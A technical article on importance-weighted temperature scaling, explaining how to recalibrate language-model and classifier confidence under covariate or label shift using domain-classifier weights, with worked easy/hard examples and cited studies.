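# Importance-weighted temperature scaling with domain classifiers

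## Calibration, temperature scaling and the problem of missing target labels

Importance-weighted temperature scaling corrects a machine-learning model's confidence on a new kind of input for which there are no labels, meaning known correct answers. It combines two older techniques. Temperature scaling raises or lowers a model's confidence with a single number, which a developer fits on labeled examples. Importance weighting lets one collection of examples stand in for another by counting some examples more heavily. The weights usually come from a domain classifier, a second, much smaller model trained to tell the two collections apart. Researchers developed the method on image classifiers and have since tried it on language models.

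A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, a calibrated model is right on about 80% of the answers to which it assigns a confidence of 0.8. In symbols, P(correct | confidence = c) = c for every c between 0 and 1. Calibration matters when someone acts on the confidence, for instance by accepting every answer above 0.8 and sending the rest to a person.

Calibration is separate from accuracy. A model that gets 60% of its answers right and assigns each one a confidence of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated, although its confidence doesn't help in deciding which answers to check. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, stress that calibration is a property of a model on a particular distribution of inputs, not a fixed trait of the model.

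### Where a language model's confidence comes from

For an image classifier the confidence is simply the largest of its class probabilities. With a language model the developer has to choose.

On multiple-choice questions, the model assigns a raw score, or logit, to each of the tokens A, B, C and D. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) converts these four logits into probabilities that sum to one and takes the largest as the model's confidence. Free-form answers have no fixed options, so one can instead average the probabilities of the tokens in the answer, but the result is often far too high. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) tests this method on mathematics problems. On GSMHard, a harder version of the grade-school set GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B answered 35% of the questions correctly, and the average gap between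 confidence and accuracy was 0.62. Once its reasoning has gone wrong, the model can assign a probability near one to the wrong answer that follows. Taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities over the whole chain of reasoning reduced the gap to 0.32.

A second source is the confidence that the model states when prompted, as a number between 0 and 1. This needs no access to the model's internals, so it also works for closed commercial systems. The numbers can be coarse and are sometimes unreadable. In Afrin and Shihab's audit of language models that grade answers, one model failed to produce a usable number up to 21% of the time.

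The third source is a separate correctness score. In one version, p(True), the developer feeds the finished answer back to the model, asks whether it is true or false, and divides the probability of "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False". An auxiliary model that takes the first model's internal activations as input can also produce such a score.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling takes two forms, one for a list of options and one for a single score. With a list, the developer divides every logit by the same positive number T before turning the logits into probabilities:

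probability of option k = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T), or softmax(z/T) for short.

Suppose the four logits are 3, 1, 0 and 0. At T = 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, the first option gets a probability of 0.81. At T = 2 it gets 0.55, and at T = 0.5 it gets 0.98. A developer who can see only the probabilities can still apply temperature scaling, because raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling them to sum to one gives exactly the same result as dividing the logits by T, as Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*.

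A stated number or a p(True) score is a single value s, which temperature scaling changes to sigmoid(logit(s)/T), where logit(s) = log(s/(1−s)) and the sigmoid is its inverse. A temperature above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5. At T = 2, for example, 0.95 falls to 0.81 and 0.2 rises to 0.33, but no temperature moves a score across 0.5.

Platt scaling, sigmoid(a·logit(s) + b), removes that limit by adding a second parameter. Temperature scaling is the special case with a = 1/T and b = 0. When Ma and colleagues fitted Platt scaling to p(True) on Llama-3.1-8B, the slope a was similar on GSM8K (0.53) and GSMHard (0.57), but the intercept b fell from 0.48 to −1.74, a downward shift that temperature scaling cannot make.

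Dividing the logits by a positive temperature keeps the largest logit the largest, so the model picks the same option and its accuracy doesn't change. If the model outputs a single score, the ranking of all its answers from least to most confident also stays the same. With several options, that ranking can change. For example, at T = 2, an answer with probability 0.55 drops to 0.39 if the remaining probability is spread evenly over three other options, while an answer with probability 0.54 drops only to 0.52 if the rest is all on one other option, so the second answer now ranks higher.

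The developer chooses the T that gives the lowest average log loss on labeled examples the model did not train on. The log loss of an example is −log of the probability the model gave to the correct label. For a single score s, it is −log(s) if the answer is right and −log(1−s) if it is wrong. A wrong answer has a loss of 3.0 at a score of 0.95 and 1.6 at a score of 0.8, so log loss heavily penalizes overconfidence.

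The best T is easy to find. Mattei and Loureiro prove that the loss is a convex function of 1/T, with a single minimum provided that the model gets at least one example wrong and does not give all options equal logits on every example. If the model makes no mistakes, the best T shrinks to zero and every answer gets full certainty. This is a real risk when the labeled set is small, and requiring T to be at least 1 prevents it. They also show that, at the minimum, the log loss observed on the examples equals the log loss expected if the rescaled probabilities were true. The fitted T therefore depends on how often, and how badly, the model errs on those examples.

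### Measuring calibration

The Brier score is the average over examples of (s − y)², the squared difference between the confidence s and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Like the log loss, it is lowest in expectation when the stated probabilities are the true ones. A guesser who is right a quarter of the time and always states a confidence of 0.25 scores 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this score as the baseline for the stated confidence of 15 leading language models. Several did worse despite reasonable accuracy, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which scored 0.367.

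Wang, Long and colleagues (2020) point out in *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation* that the Brier score is a flawed measure of calibration because it also reflects the model's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. This does little harm when comparing results before and after temperature scaling of a single score, because the ranking stays the same and any change in the expected Brier score therefore comes from calibration.

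Expected calibration error, or ECE, looks at calibration alone. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the absolute difference between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages these differences, giving each bin its share of the examples:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|.

An ECE of 0.10 means that confidence and accuracy differ by ten percentage points on average. ECE is easy to interpret but unreliable on small samples. Afrin and Shihab had 24 test questions per transfer, sorted into four bins of six. In such a test, a binomial calculation gives an expected ECE of about 0.13 even for a perfectly calibrated model whose answers all have a confidence of about 0.8. Six answers can't be exactly 80% correct, and because ECE takes absolute values, chance deviations in different bins add up instead of cancelling. With 2,400 answers, the expected ECE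 would be about 0.013. ECE also depends on the choice of bins, and a useless model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.6 gets an ECE near zero if about 60% of its answers are correct. The log loss and the Brier score are therefore better primary measures in small tests.

### A temperature from the wrong distribution

Everything so far assumes labeled examples similar to the inputs the model will receive in use. Often the developer has labeled examples from one distribution, the source, but only unlabeled inputs from the distribution on which the model will be used, the target.

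In an invented example, a model assigns a confidence of 0.95 to every answer but is right on only 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones. Three quarters of the source questions are easy, so accuracy there is 80%, and a temperature of 2.1 lowers the confidence to match. In the target, three quarters of the questions are hard, so accuracy is 60% and the right temperature is 7.3. With the source temperature, the model's confidence on the target would still be 0.80, which is 20 percentage points too high.

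Jin and colleagues tested four language models on multiple-choice questions from school science, medicine and general knowledge. They tested each model once with a temperature fitted on matched questions and once with a temperature fitted on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and responses.

| Model | ECE, uncorrected | ECE, T from Alpaca | ECE, T from matched questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 |
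| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 |

For two of the models, the borrowed temperature was worse than no correction. For OLMo-2, it worked about as well as the matched temperature, and the developer could not have known from the Alpaca data alone which case applied. This is a harsh test because Alpaca differs from the test questions in both format and subject.

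Calibration also worsens when the dataset changes but the format stays the same. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, trained Llama3-8B further on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and found an ECE of 6.5% on that dataset. The same training recipe gave an ECE of 25.4% on CommonsenseQA, which is also multiple-choice. Accuracy dropped from 93% to 72%, but confidence barely changed.

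Difficulty seems to account for much of this. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language models are more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest. In the experiments of Ma and colleagues, the fitted temperature for the answer tokens of Llama-3.1-8B was 1.82 on GSM8K and 2.37 on GSMHard. Applying the GSM8K temperature to GSMHard lowered the ECE by 0.083 relative to no correction, while applying the GSMHard temperature to GSM8K raised it by 0.213. A temperature fitted on an easy source thus tends to undercorrect on a hard target, and one fitted on a hard source can overcorrect. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) reports undercorrection in image models, where every baseline method produced a temperature below the best value for the target because accuracy on the source overestimated accuracy on the target.

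The standard remedy is to refit T for each new dataset or domain. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) follows and defends this protocol. Refitting requires labeled examples from the new domain, which may be slow and expensive to get.

Unlabeled target inputs cannot replace target labels without some further assumption. Afrin and Shihab prove this with two targets that have identical inputs and scores, but the answers are right a quarter of the time in one and three quarters of the time in the other. Any procedure that uses no target labels must output the same confidence for both, so it will be off by 0.25 or more in at least one. Importance weighting avoids this problem by assuming covariate shift (the inputs change in frequency, but the probability of each label given the input does not) and a source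 that contains every kind of input found in the target.

### The procedure in five steps

Under that assumption, the source's easy and hard questions are enough to solve the problem in the invented example. The source has enough of both, but in the wrong proportions.

1. Collect unlabeled inputs from the target, and set aside labeled source examples that the model did not train on.
2. Train the domain classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. It needs no labels beyond the origin of each input.
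3. Convert the classifier's output into importance weights. The weight of an input x is w(x) = q(x)/p(x), its frequency in the target divided by its frequency in the source. If the classifier saw equal numbers of both, this is the probability it gives to "target" divided by the probability it gives to "source". In the example a hard question gets 0.75/0.25 = 3 and an easy one gets 1/3.
4. Fit T on the labeled source examples by log loss as before, but multiply each example's loss by its weight. The weighted accuracy in the example comes to 60%, and the fitted temperature to 7.3, the right value for the target.
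5. Check the weights before using the result. A classifier that separates the two sets perfectly has found no common ground between them, and a handful of examples with enormous weights can decide T on their own. If a few target labels are within reach, test the temperature on them.

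## When weighted source examples can replace target labels

The developer wants the temperature with the lowest average log loss on the target, but can compute log loss only on the labeled source examples. Multiplying each source example's loss by its importance weight turns the source average into the target average if covariate shift holds and every kind of input in the target also occurs in the source, a condition called overlap.

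### The target-risk identity

Let p stand for the source distribution, q for the target distribution, and ℓ(x, y) for the loss on input x with label y at some fixed temperature. The average loss on the target is

E_target[ℓ(x, y)] = Σₓ Σᵧ q(x) · q(y|x) · ℓ(x, y).

Under covariate shift q(y|x) equals p(y|x), so one can replace the unknown target labels with source labels:

= Σₓ Σᵧ q(x) · p(y|x) · ℓ(x, y).

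Next, multiply and divide by p(x). Overlap makes this legitimate, because p(x) is then above zero wherever q(x) is:

= Σₓ Σᵧ p(x) · p(y|x) · [q(x)/p(x)] · ℓ(x, y).

The product p(x) · p(y|x) is the probability of drawing this input and label from the source, and the ratio in brackets is the importance weight w(x). Therefore

E_target[ℓ(x, y)] = E_source[w(x) · ℓ(x, y)].

Pampari and Ermon (2020), in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, derive the identity this way, with integrals in place of sums. They define the support of a distribution as the set of inputs where its density is zero, so the inclusion in their overlap condition looks backwards under the usual definition. The correct condition is that q(x) > 0 implies p(x) > 0. The source may contain inputs that never occur in the target, and these get a weight of zero.

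Afrin and Shihab also require the score to be a fixed function of the complete input. If the model's stated confidence varies from run to run, the random seed counts as part of the input. Updating the model after collecting the source scores breaks this requirement because the same input may then get a different score.

The identity holds at every temperature, so the T that minimizes the expected weighted loss on the source also minimizes the expected loss on the target. It also holds for the Brier score and accuracy, because they too are averages over single examples. ECE takes absolute values of averages within bins, so the developer has to compute the weighted accuracy and weighted confidence in each bin before taking their difference. With estimated weights and a finite source sample, the equality is only approximate.

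### Easy and hard questions

Suppose a model assigns a confidence of 0.9 to every answer. In both the source and the target, it is right on 90% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones. Easy questions make up 80% of the source and 20% of the target, so accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84 in the source and 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.66 in the target.

If every answer has the same score, log loss is lowest when the rescaled score equals the accuracy. The best temperature is therefore logit(0.9)/logit(0.84) = 1.33 for the source and logit(0.9)/logit(0.66) = 3.31 for the target.

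| Temperature | Confidence | Log loss, source | Log loss, target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no correction) | 0.90 | 0.457 | 0.852 |
| 1.33 | 0.84 | 0.440 | 0.738 |
| 3.31 | 0.66 | 0.522 | 0.641 |

A developer who looks only at the unweighted source loss would reject the temperature of 3.31, which is worse there than no correction.

The weights are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for an easy question and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for a hard one. In a set of 1,000 labeled source questions, the model answers 720 of the 800 easy ones and 120 of the 200 hard ones correctly. After weighting, the correct answers count for 720 × 0.25 + 120 × 4 = 660, and all the answers count for 800 × 0.25 + 200 × 4 = 1,000. This gives a weighted accuracy of 0.66 and a fitted temperature of 3.31 without using any target labels.

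The correction makes the model calibrated on the target as a whole, since answers with a confidence of 0.66 are right 66% of the time. It doesn't help the model separate easy questions from hard ones. The model is now underconfident by 24 percentage points on the easy questions and overconfident by 6 on the hard ones.

If the source in the same example had only easy questions, one of the conditions would fail. Every source example would get the same weight, the weighted accuracy would be 0.9, and the fitted temperature would be 1, leaving the confidence 24 points too high. The average of the exact weights over the source equals the share of the target that the source covers, so an average of 0.2 instead of 1 would reveal the problem. Rescaling the weights to average 1, as Afrin and Shihab do with their estimated weights, hides it.

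Suppose instead that the source has both kinds of question, but the target's hard questions are harder and the model gets 40% of them right. The weighted source accuracy is still 0.66, but the true target accuracy is 0.50. The error of 0.16 is the change in accuracy on hard questions (0.20) times their share of the target (0.8). In general, the error in the estimated accuracy is the average change in accuracy over the target's inputs, so improvements on some questions can offset losses on others.

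### When the weights change nothing

Sometimes the unweighted fit is already right. Suppose the model is still right on 90% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones, but assigns confidences of 0.988 and 0.692. A temperature of 2 lowers these to 0.9 and 0.6. That temperature is best for each type of question separately, so it is also best for any mixture of the two.

Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives a short general proof, which carries over to temperature scaling. Let a be the accuracy among answers with a given score, and suppose that it is the same in source and target. If the rescaled score is r, the expected log loss exceeds its minimum by

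a · log(a/r) + (1 − a) · log((1 − a)/(1 − r)).

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and is zero only when r = a. If one temperature makes r equal to a at every score, it gives the lowest possible loss at each score. That temperature is then the best one regardless of the weights or how often each score occurs.

The unweighted fit is right if accuracy at each score is the same in both domains and temperature scaling can reproduce that accuracy. Covariate shift doesn't guarantee either condition. In the original easy/hard example, covariate shift holds, yet accuracy at a score of 0.9 is 0.84 in the source and 0.66 in the target, because questions of different difficulty get the same score. No function of the score alone can fit both domains.

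*Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) fits a calibration method called TAC on scores and correctness labels from one question set and applies it to another, without weighting the examples. This lowered ECE by about 14 points on average relative to the raw scores. It worked best between TriviaQA (trivia questions) and SciQ (science questions), and less well when PopQA was the source or the target. This suggests that accuracy at a given score is partly stable across related question sets, which leaves less for weights to correct there.

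A single temperature may not fit that relation even when it is perfectly stable. Suppose the model assigns 0.95 to easy questions and 0.90 to hard ones, with accuracy still at 90% and 60%. The easy questions then need a temperature of 1.34, and the hard ones need 5.42.

| Fit | T | Confidence on easy (accuracy 0.90) | Confidence on hard (accuracy 0.60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted source | 1.60 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
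| Weighted source | 3.25 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

Both fits are compromises between the easy and hard questions. The unweighted fit favors the easy ones because the source has more of them, and the weighted fit favors the hard ones because they make up most of the target. Platt scaling has two parameters and could match both accuracies exactly, in which case the weights would again make no difference.

A family of models is misspecified when no member of it matches the truth. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, trace the role of misspecification back to a 2000 paper by Hidetoshi Shimodaira. They illustrate it with a straight line fitted to a quadratic curve. The best line depends on which part of the curve the inputs come from, so an unweighted fit finds the best line for the source, and weighting is needed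 to find the best one for the target. They prove a similar result for kernel ridge regression, a much more flexible method, whenever the true function lies outside what the method can represent.

Weighting can increase error when it isn't needed. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) proves that with a well-specified model, the unweighted fit has the best worst-case error of any method, up to a constant factor. The paper's error bound for the weighted fit is larger and requires an upper limit on the weights. The paper also shows that when the model is misspecified, the unweighted fit can converge to the wrong answer even with unlimited data, while the weighted fit converges to the right one.

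Ge and colleagues argue that modern models are large enough to be nearly well specified. That argument doesn't carry over to temperature scaling, because the developer fits only one parameter, however large the network, and can't expect it to make confidence match accuracy on every kind of input. Results from training whole networks may not carry over either, for the same reason. Gogolashvili and colleagues cite a study in which the effect of the weights faded once a deep network had learned to separate the classes. A network can fit nearly all its training examples whatever their weights, whereas fitting a single temperature means trading some examples off against others. The trade-off can still be small. In one of Afrin and Shihab's simulations, with a mild shift, weighting made almost no difference.

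### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Covariate shift is a strong assumption, and unlabeled target data can't show whether it holds. Afrin and Shihab use two targets that are indistinguishable without labels to prove that no method can work without some assumption of this kind. Both targets consist of copies of a single input, which the model gets right with probability 1/4 in target A and 3/4 in target B. A method must output the same confidence c for both, so its calibration errors, |c − 1/4| in A and |c − 3/4| in B, add up to at least 1/2, and at least one is 1/4 or more.

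The best choice is c = 0.5, which is off by 1/4 in both. Randomizing the output doesn't help, because its distribution would still be the same in A and B, so the expected errors would still add up to at least 1/2. More unlabeled data doesn't help either, because it has the same distribution in both targets.

The proof also shows why importance weighting needs both its conditions. If the source contains many labeled copies of this input and the model gets a quarter of them right, covariate shift rules out target B. If the source doesn't contain the input at all, both A and B are compatible with covariate shift, so the problem remains.

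*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general version for accuracy. Without further assumptions about the classifier, its target accuracy is identifiable only if the source data, the target inputs and the assumptions about the shift together allow just one q(y|x).

In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about methods that return a list of plausible labels instead of a confidence. They construct two targets with the same inputs but different labels, and show that any label-free method reliable on both must return longer lists than necessary on one of them. Such a method can always stay reliable by listing every label, but that list is useless. A single confidence has no equivalent safe value,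 since even 0.5 is wrong in both A and B.

### Label shift

Label shift is another way to connect source and target, besides covariate shift. Under label shift, the frequencies of the labels change but the distribution of inputs for each label stays the same, so q(x|y) = p(x|y). *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) gives the example of a bank that sorts customer messages by intent. Normally one message in ten is a complaint. After a service outage four in ten are, but the complaints read the same as before.

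The derivation of the weighted loss works as before, except that the weight now depends on the label:

E_target[ℓ(x, y)] = E_source[(q(y)/p(y)) · ℓ(x, y)].

A complaint gets a weight of 0.4/0.1 = 4 and any other message gets 0.6/0.9 = 0.67. Since the target has no labels, the developer has to estimate its label frequencies, q(y), from the model's predictions. One standard method, expectation–maximization (EM), starts with a guess at them, adjusts every prediction to fit the guess, averages the adjusted predictions to get a better guess, and repeats.

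EM also needs the label frequencies of the source, and a language model that was never trained on the task has none. Iqbal and colleagues use the model's average prediction on a development set as a substitute. With Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities over a given list of options, this lowered ECE under simulated label shift by 2.7 points on financial sentiment and 1.8 points on hate speech. It had no significant effect on three other datasets, and recalibrating on labeled development data lowered the error much more.

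According to *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018), the covariate shift assumption fits tasks that predict an effect from its cause, and the label shift assumption fits tasks that predict a cause from its effect. During an epidemic, for example, a disease becomes more common but still causes the same symptoms. The probability that someone with a cough has the disease therefore rises, which violates the covariate shift assumption.

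Choosing the wrong assumption can produce a wrong error estimate. Garg and colleagues construct a case in which the same source data and target inputs imply one error rate under covariate shift and another under label shift. The easy/hard example can also imply two different error rates if the target is 60% easy instead of 20%. Under covariate shift, accuracy on this target is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.78.

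For label shift, the labels are "right" and "wrong". In the source, 6/7 of the right answers and 1/2 of the wrong answers are on easy questions. Label shift keeps these fractions fixed, so if the target accuracy is a, the share of easy questions must be (6/7)a + (1/2)(1 − a). Setting this to 0.6 gives a = 0.28. The model would then be right on only 40% of easy questions and 10% of hard ones. The same unlabeled data therefore imply an accuracy of either 78% or 28%, depending on which kind of shift is assumed.

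Unlabeled data can occasionally rule out label shift. The original target, with 20% easy questions, is impossible under label shift because half the questions would be easy even if every answer were wrong. Unlabeled data cannot rule out covariate shift in this way, because covariate shift allows any mixture of inputs that the source covers.

### When the label is "the answer is correct"

For a language model, the label usually records whether the answer is correct, and x can include both the question and the answer. Correctness then hardly depends on the dataset. For example, "Paris" is the right answer to a question about the capital of France in any dataset. If x is the complete text, the condition that labels stay the same given x is therefore almost always met, but source and target barely overlap because very few texts appear in both. In practice, the weights are computed from a coarser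 description of the text, so the model must be right equally often in source and target on texts with the same description. This is a much stronger assumption, and whether it holds depends on how the text is represented.

The easy/hard example is partly realistic. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* found that overconfidence grows with difficulty, so a change in the mix of difficulties should change the best temperature. But the weights also assume that "hard" questions from two datasets are equally hard for the model, which doesn't follow from that finding.

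Differences in grading are a more concrete threat. Afrin and Shihab's eight domains use different rules for grading answers. In SQuAD, a reading-comprehension set, a correct answer must contain the reference answer or reach a word-overlap score (token F1) of 0.60. In TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, a score of 0.40 is enough. An answer that scores 0.50 without containing the reference is correct under the TruthfulQA rule but wrong under the SQuAD rule. Importance weights correct only for differences in the inputs, so they cannot correct for a change in the grading rule.

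This problem goes beyond one study. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) lists three families of grading methods, based on shared words, embedding similarity, or another language model's verdict. Many of these methods produce a continuous score, so the researcher has to choose a threshold for counting an answer as correct. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) finds that BLEU and ROUGE, which both measure word overlap, disagree substantially with each other and with language-model judges. Sampling a judge again can also change its verdict on the same answer.

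Random verdicts don't in themselves violate covariate shift. The identity allows p(y|x) to be anything between 0 and 1, so a judge can accept a borderline answer 70% of the time as long as it would do the same on the target. Using a different judge, prompt or threshold on the source than on the target can break the assumption. A developer can avoid this by grading the source answers with the rule that will define success on the target. Changes in the world can also break the assumption, and they are harder to avoid. For example, the correct answer to a question about who currently holds an office may change between when the developer collects the source data and when the model is in use.

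A modest number of target labels can expose a large violation. In the easy/hard example, the weighted source examples predict a target accuracy of 0.66. If the developer grades 100 random target answers and finds only 50 correct, the observed accuracy is more than three standard errors below the prediction, and the developer should not use the weighted temperature.

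## Training the domain classifier and turning its output into weights

The importance weight is the ratio of two frequencies, q(x)/p(x). The developer knows neither frequency but can estimate their ratio directly with the domain classifier.

### The odds formula

Pool n_source source texts with n_target target texts, and let c(x) be the probability that a text x from this pool came from the target. Bayes' rule gives

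c(x) = n_target · q(x) / (n_target · q(x) + n_source · p(x)).

In the ratio c(x)/(1 − c(x)) the denominators cancel, which leaves (n_target/n_source) · q(x)/p(x). Therefore

w(x) = (n_source/n_target) · c(x)/(1 − c(x)).

With 1,000 source and 250 target texts, a text with c = 0.5 gets a weight of 4. It is equally likely to have come from either set, but the source set is four times as large, so such a text must be four times as common in the target distribution as in the source distribution. A text with c = 0.2 gets a weight of 1, because 0.2 is the target set's share of the pooled texts.

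If the software balances the two classes during training, the constant is 1. *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Park, Bastani and colleagues, 2020) uses this balanced version, but its classifier outputs the probability of "source", which equals 1/(1 + w(x)). Which class the software codes as 1 is worth checking, because mixing them up inverts every weight.

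A wrong constant multiplies all the weights by the same number, which rescales the weighted loss equally at every temperature and doesn't change the best T. The constant matters, however, if the developer caps the weights at a fixed value. With true weights of 1, 4 and 12, a cap of 10 changes only the largest. If the developer forgets a factor of 4, the weights become 0.25, 1 and 3, and the cap changes none of them. Afrin and Shihab avoid this problem by capping at the 95th percentile of the weights, which scales with the constant. The constant also matters when the developer checks overlap by testing whether the weights average 1.

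### Choosing the texts and scoring them

The classifier's source texts must come from the same distribution as the labeled examples the developer will use to fit T, but they can be different, unlabeled texts. Meghrazi and Li (2026), in *Backward Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift*, train their classifier on one set of source inputs and compute weights for another.

The source and target sets should have the same formatting. If only the source prompts begin with "Question:", a classifier can separate the sets by that word alone and will give every source text a tiny weight, even if the questions are alike. The developer must also decide whether to include the model's answer. Afrin and Shihab use only the question. An answer may show signs of a problem, such as hedging or unusual length, but including it also gives the classifier more ways to separate the two sets.

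The simplest classifier, logistic regression, models the log odds as a weighted sum of the features, so the log of the importance weight is also a weighted sum of the features, plus a constant. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) notes that this form is exactly right when both distributions belong to the same exponential family, for example two normal distributions with the same covariance. It also proves that a classifier whose log loss is close to the lowest possible gives usable weights once the extreme ones are truncated. Log loss on held-out texts is therefore a natural criterion for choosing among classifiers.

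A text classifier may have thousands of features and only a few hundred training texts. Without a penalty on the coefficients, it can separate the training texts perfectly by chance, which drives the odds towards zero or infinity. Regularization pulls the weights closer together, and *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) adjusts the strength of regularization to control how large the ratios become. If the penalty is too strong, all the weights approach the same value and the correction disappears. Afrin and Shihab used logistic regression with a moderate squared penalty. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) used 50 small decision trees with strong penalties, without tuning.

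Even a well-regularized classifier can give unstable weights when c is close to 1. Raising c from 0.50 to 0.51 increases the odds by 4%, but raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 roughly doubles them, from 49 to 99. *Locally Optimized Random Forests* (2019) found that classifier-based weights followed the general trend of the true ratio but had high variance, even with a single variable.

Overfitting has a further effect on the texts the classifier trained on. A classifier that has memorized a source text gives it a c near zero, and hence a weight near zero, even if many target texts resemble it. Pampari and Ermon suspect that this spoiled some of their image experiments, in which the source had far more images than the target. Cross-fitting prevents it by scoring each source text with a classifier that has not trained on that text:

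1. Split the source texts and the target texts into five folds each.
2. Train a classifier on four folds of each.
3. Use it to compute weights for the source texts in the fifth fold only.
4. Repeat until every source text has a weight.

*Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) computes each classifier's constant from the sizes of its own training folds. With 1,000 source and 250 target texts, each classifier trains on 800 and 200, so the constant is still 4, but it would vary between classifiers if the folds were uneven.

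Cross-fitting also matters for error bars. According to *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023), the usual theory requires a limit on the ratio estimator's complexity (the Donsker condition) that modern machine-learning estimators often violate, and sample splitting removes this requirement. Afrin and Shihab did not cross-fit because they had too few texts. Lin, Li and colleagues also scored the texts they had trained their classifier on, although their strong penalties should have limited the damage.

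### Calibrating the domain classifier

People usually judge a classifier by its AUROC, here the probability that it ranks a random target text above a random source text. AUROC depends only on the ranking, whereas the weights depend on the probabilities themselves. In the easy/hard example, with equally many source and target texts, the correct probabilities of "target" are 0.8 for a hard question and 0.2 for an easy one. An underconfident and an overconfident classifier can rank the questions just as well:

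| c, hard | c, easy | Weights, hard and easy | Weighted accuracy | Fitted T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.33 and 0.43 | 0.73 | 2.24 |
| 0.8 (correct) | 0.2 (correct) | 4 and 0.25 | 0.66 | 3.31 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 and 0.11 | 0.61 | 4.73 |

All three have an AUROC of 0.80, but only the middle one gives the right temperature.

Park and colleagues prove that if no weight exceeds U, the mean squared error of the weights is at most 2(1 + U)⁴ times the amount by which the classifier's Brier score exceeds its lowest possible value. For U = 4, the factor is 1,250. The bound is loose, but it shows why small errors in c can cause large errors in the weights when some weights are large.

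The developer can calibrate the domain classifier with Platt scaling or with isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing step function. Both need held-out source and target texts, which cross-fitting provides.

Better probabilities don't always give a better correction. Meghrazi and Li tested this on the Dry Bean dataset, where a model identifies bean varieties from 16 measurements. They created the shifts, so they knew the true weights. Four ways of calibrating the domain classifier reduced the mean squared error of the weights in all 24 combinations of method and shift. Yet when the target contained more beans that were hard for the model to identify, all four worsened the estimate of the model's error rate on the target. In the milder of these shifts, the true error rate was 27.4%. The estimate was 8.1 percentage points too low with the original weights and 10.4 to 12.1 points too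 low with weights from the calibrated classifiers.

The reason is that the estimated error rate equals the share of the total weight that falls on wrong answers, while the mean squared error averages over all the examples. A calibrated classifier gives the right weight on average to examples with the same c. The ones the model gets wrong may need more weight than the others, but they all get the same weight. Meghrazi and Li did not fit temperatures, but the same problem should affect temperature scaling. If a model gives every answer the same confidence, the weights affect the fitted T only through the share that falls on wrong answers.

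### Choosing the representation

*Beyond IPS* (2026), a study of advertising systems, states that the weights are reliable only if the classifier's probabilities are reliable and the representation preserves the differences between the distributions. The second condition is harder to satisfy with text, and the choice of representation matters more than the choice of classifier.

If φ(x) is the representation of a text, the exact weight computed from it is the average of the full weights over all source texts with the same representation:

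w_φ(z) = E_source[w(x) | φ(x) = z].

Averaging makes the weights less extreme, but too much averaging removes the correction. In the easy/hard example, every question has a confidence of 0.9, so a classifier that receives only the confidence cannot separate easy questions from hard ones. Every question therefore gets the average weight, 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 4 = 1, and the fitted temperature stays at the source value of 1.33 instead of the target value of 3.31.

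A rich embedding comes close to using the complete text, which makes covariate shift plausible. But it also records topic, style and length, so the classifier may identify hardly any source texts as similar to the target.

Temperature scaling doesn't need all this detail, because the loss on each text depends only on the model's score and whether its answer is right. If the features include the score, the weighted loss is correct whenever the model is equally accurate in both domains on texts with the same features. The ideal features therefore predict errors and can leave out anything that only shows where a text came from.

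For example, Meghrazi and Li shifted the mix of beans along a measurement that had little to do with the model's errors, and the true error rate fell from 8.7% to 3.6%. They compared weights based on all 16 measurements with weights based only on the model's sorted class probabilities. The weights based on class probabilities correlated less with the true weights but estimated the new error rate to within 0.2 percentage points.

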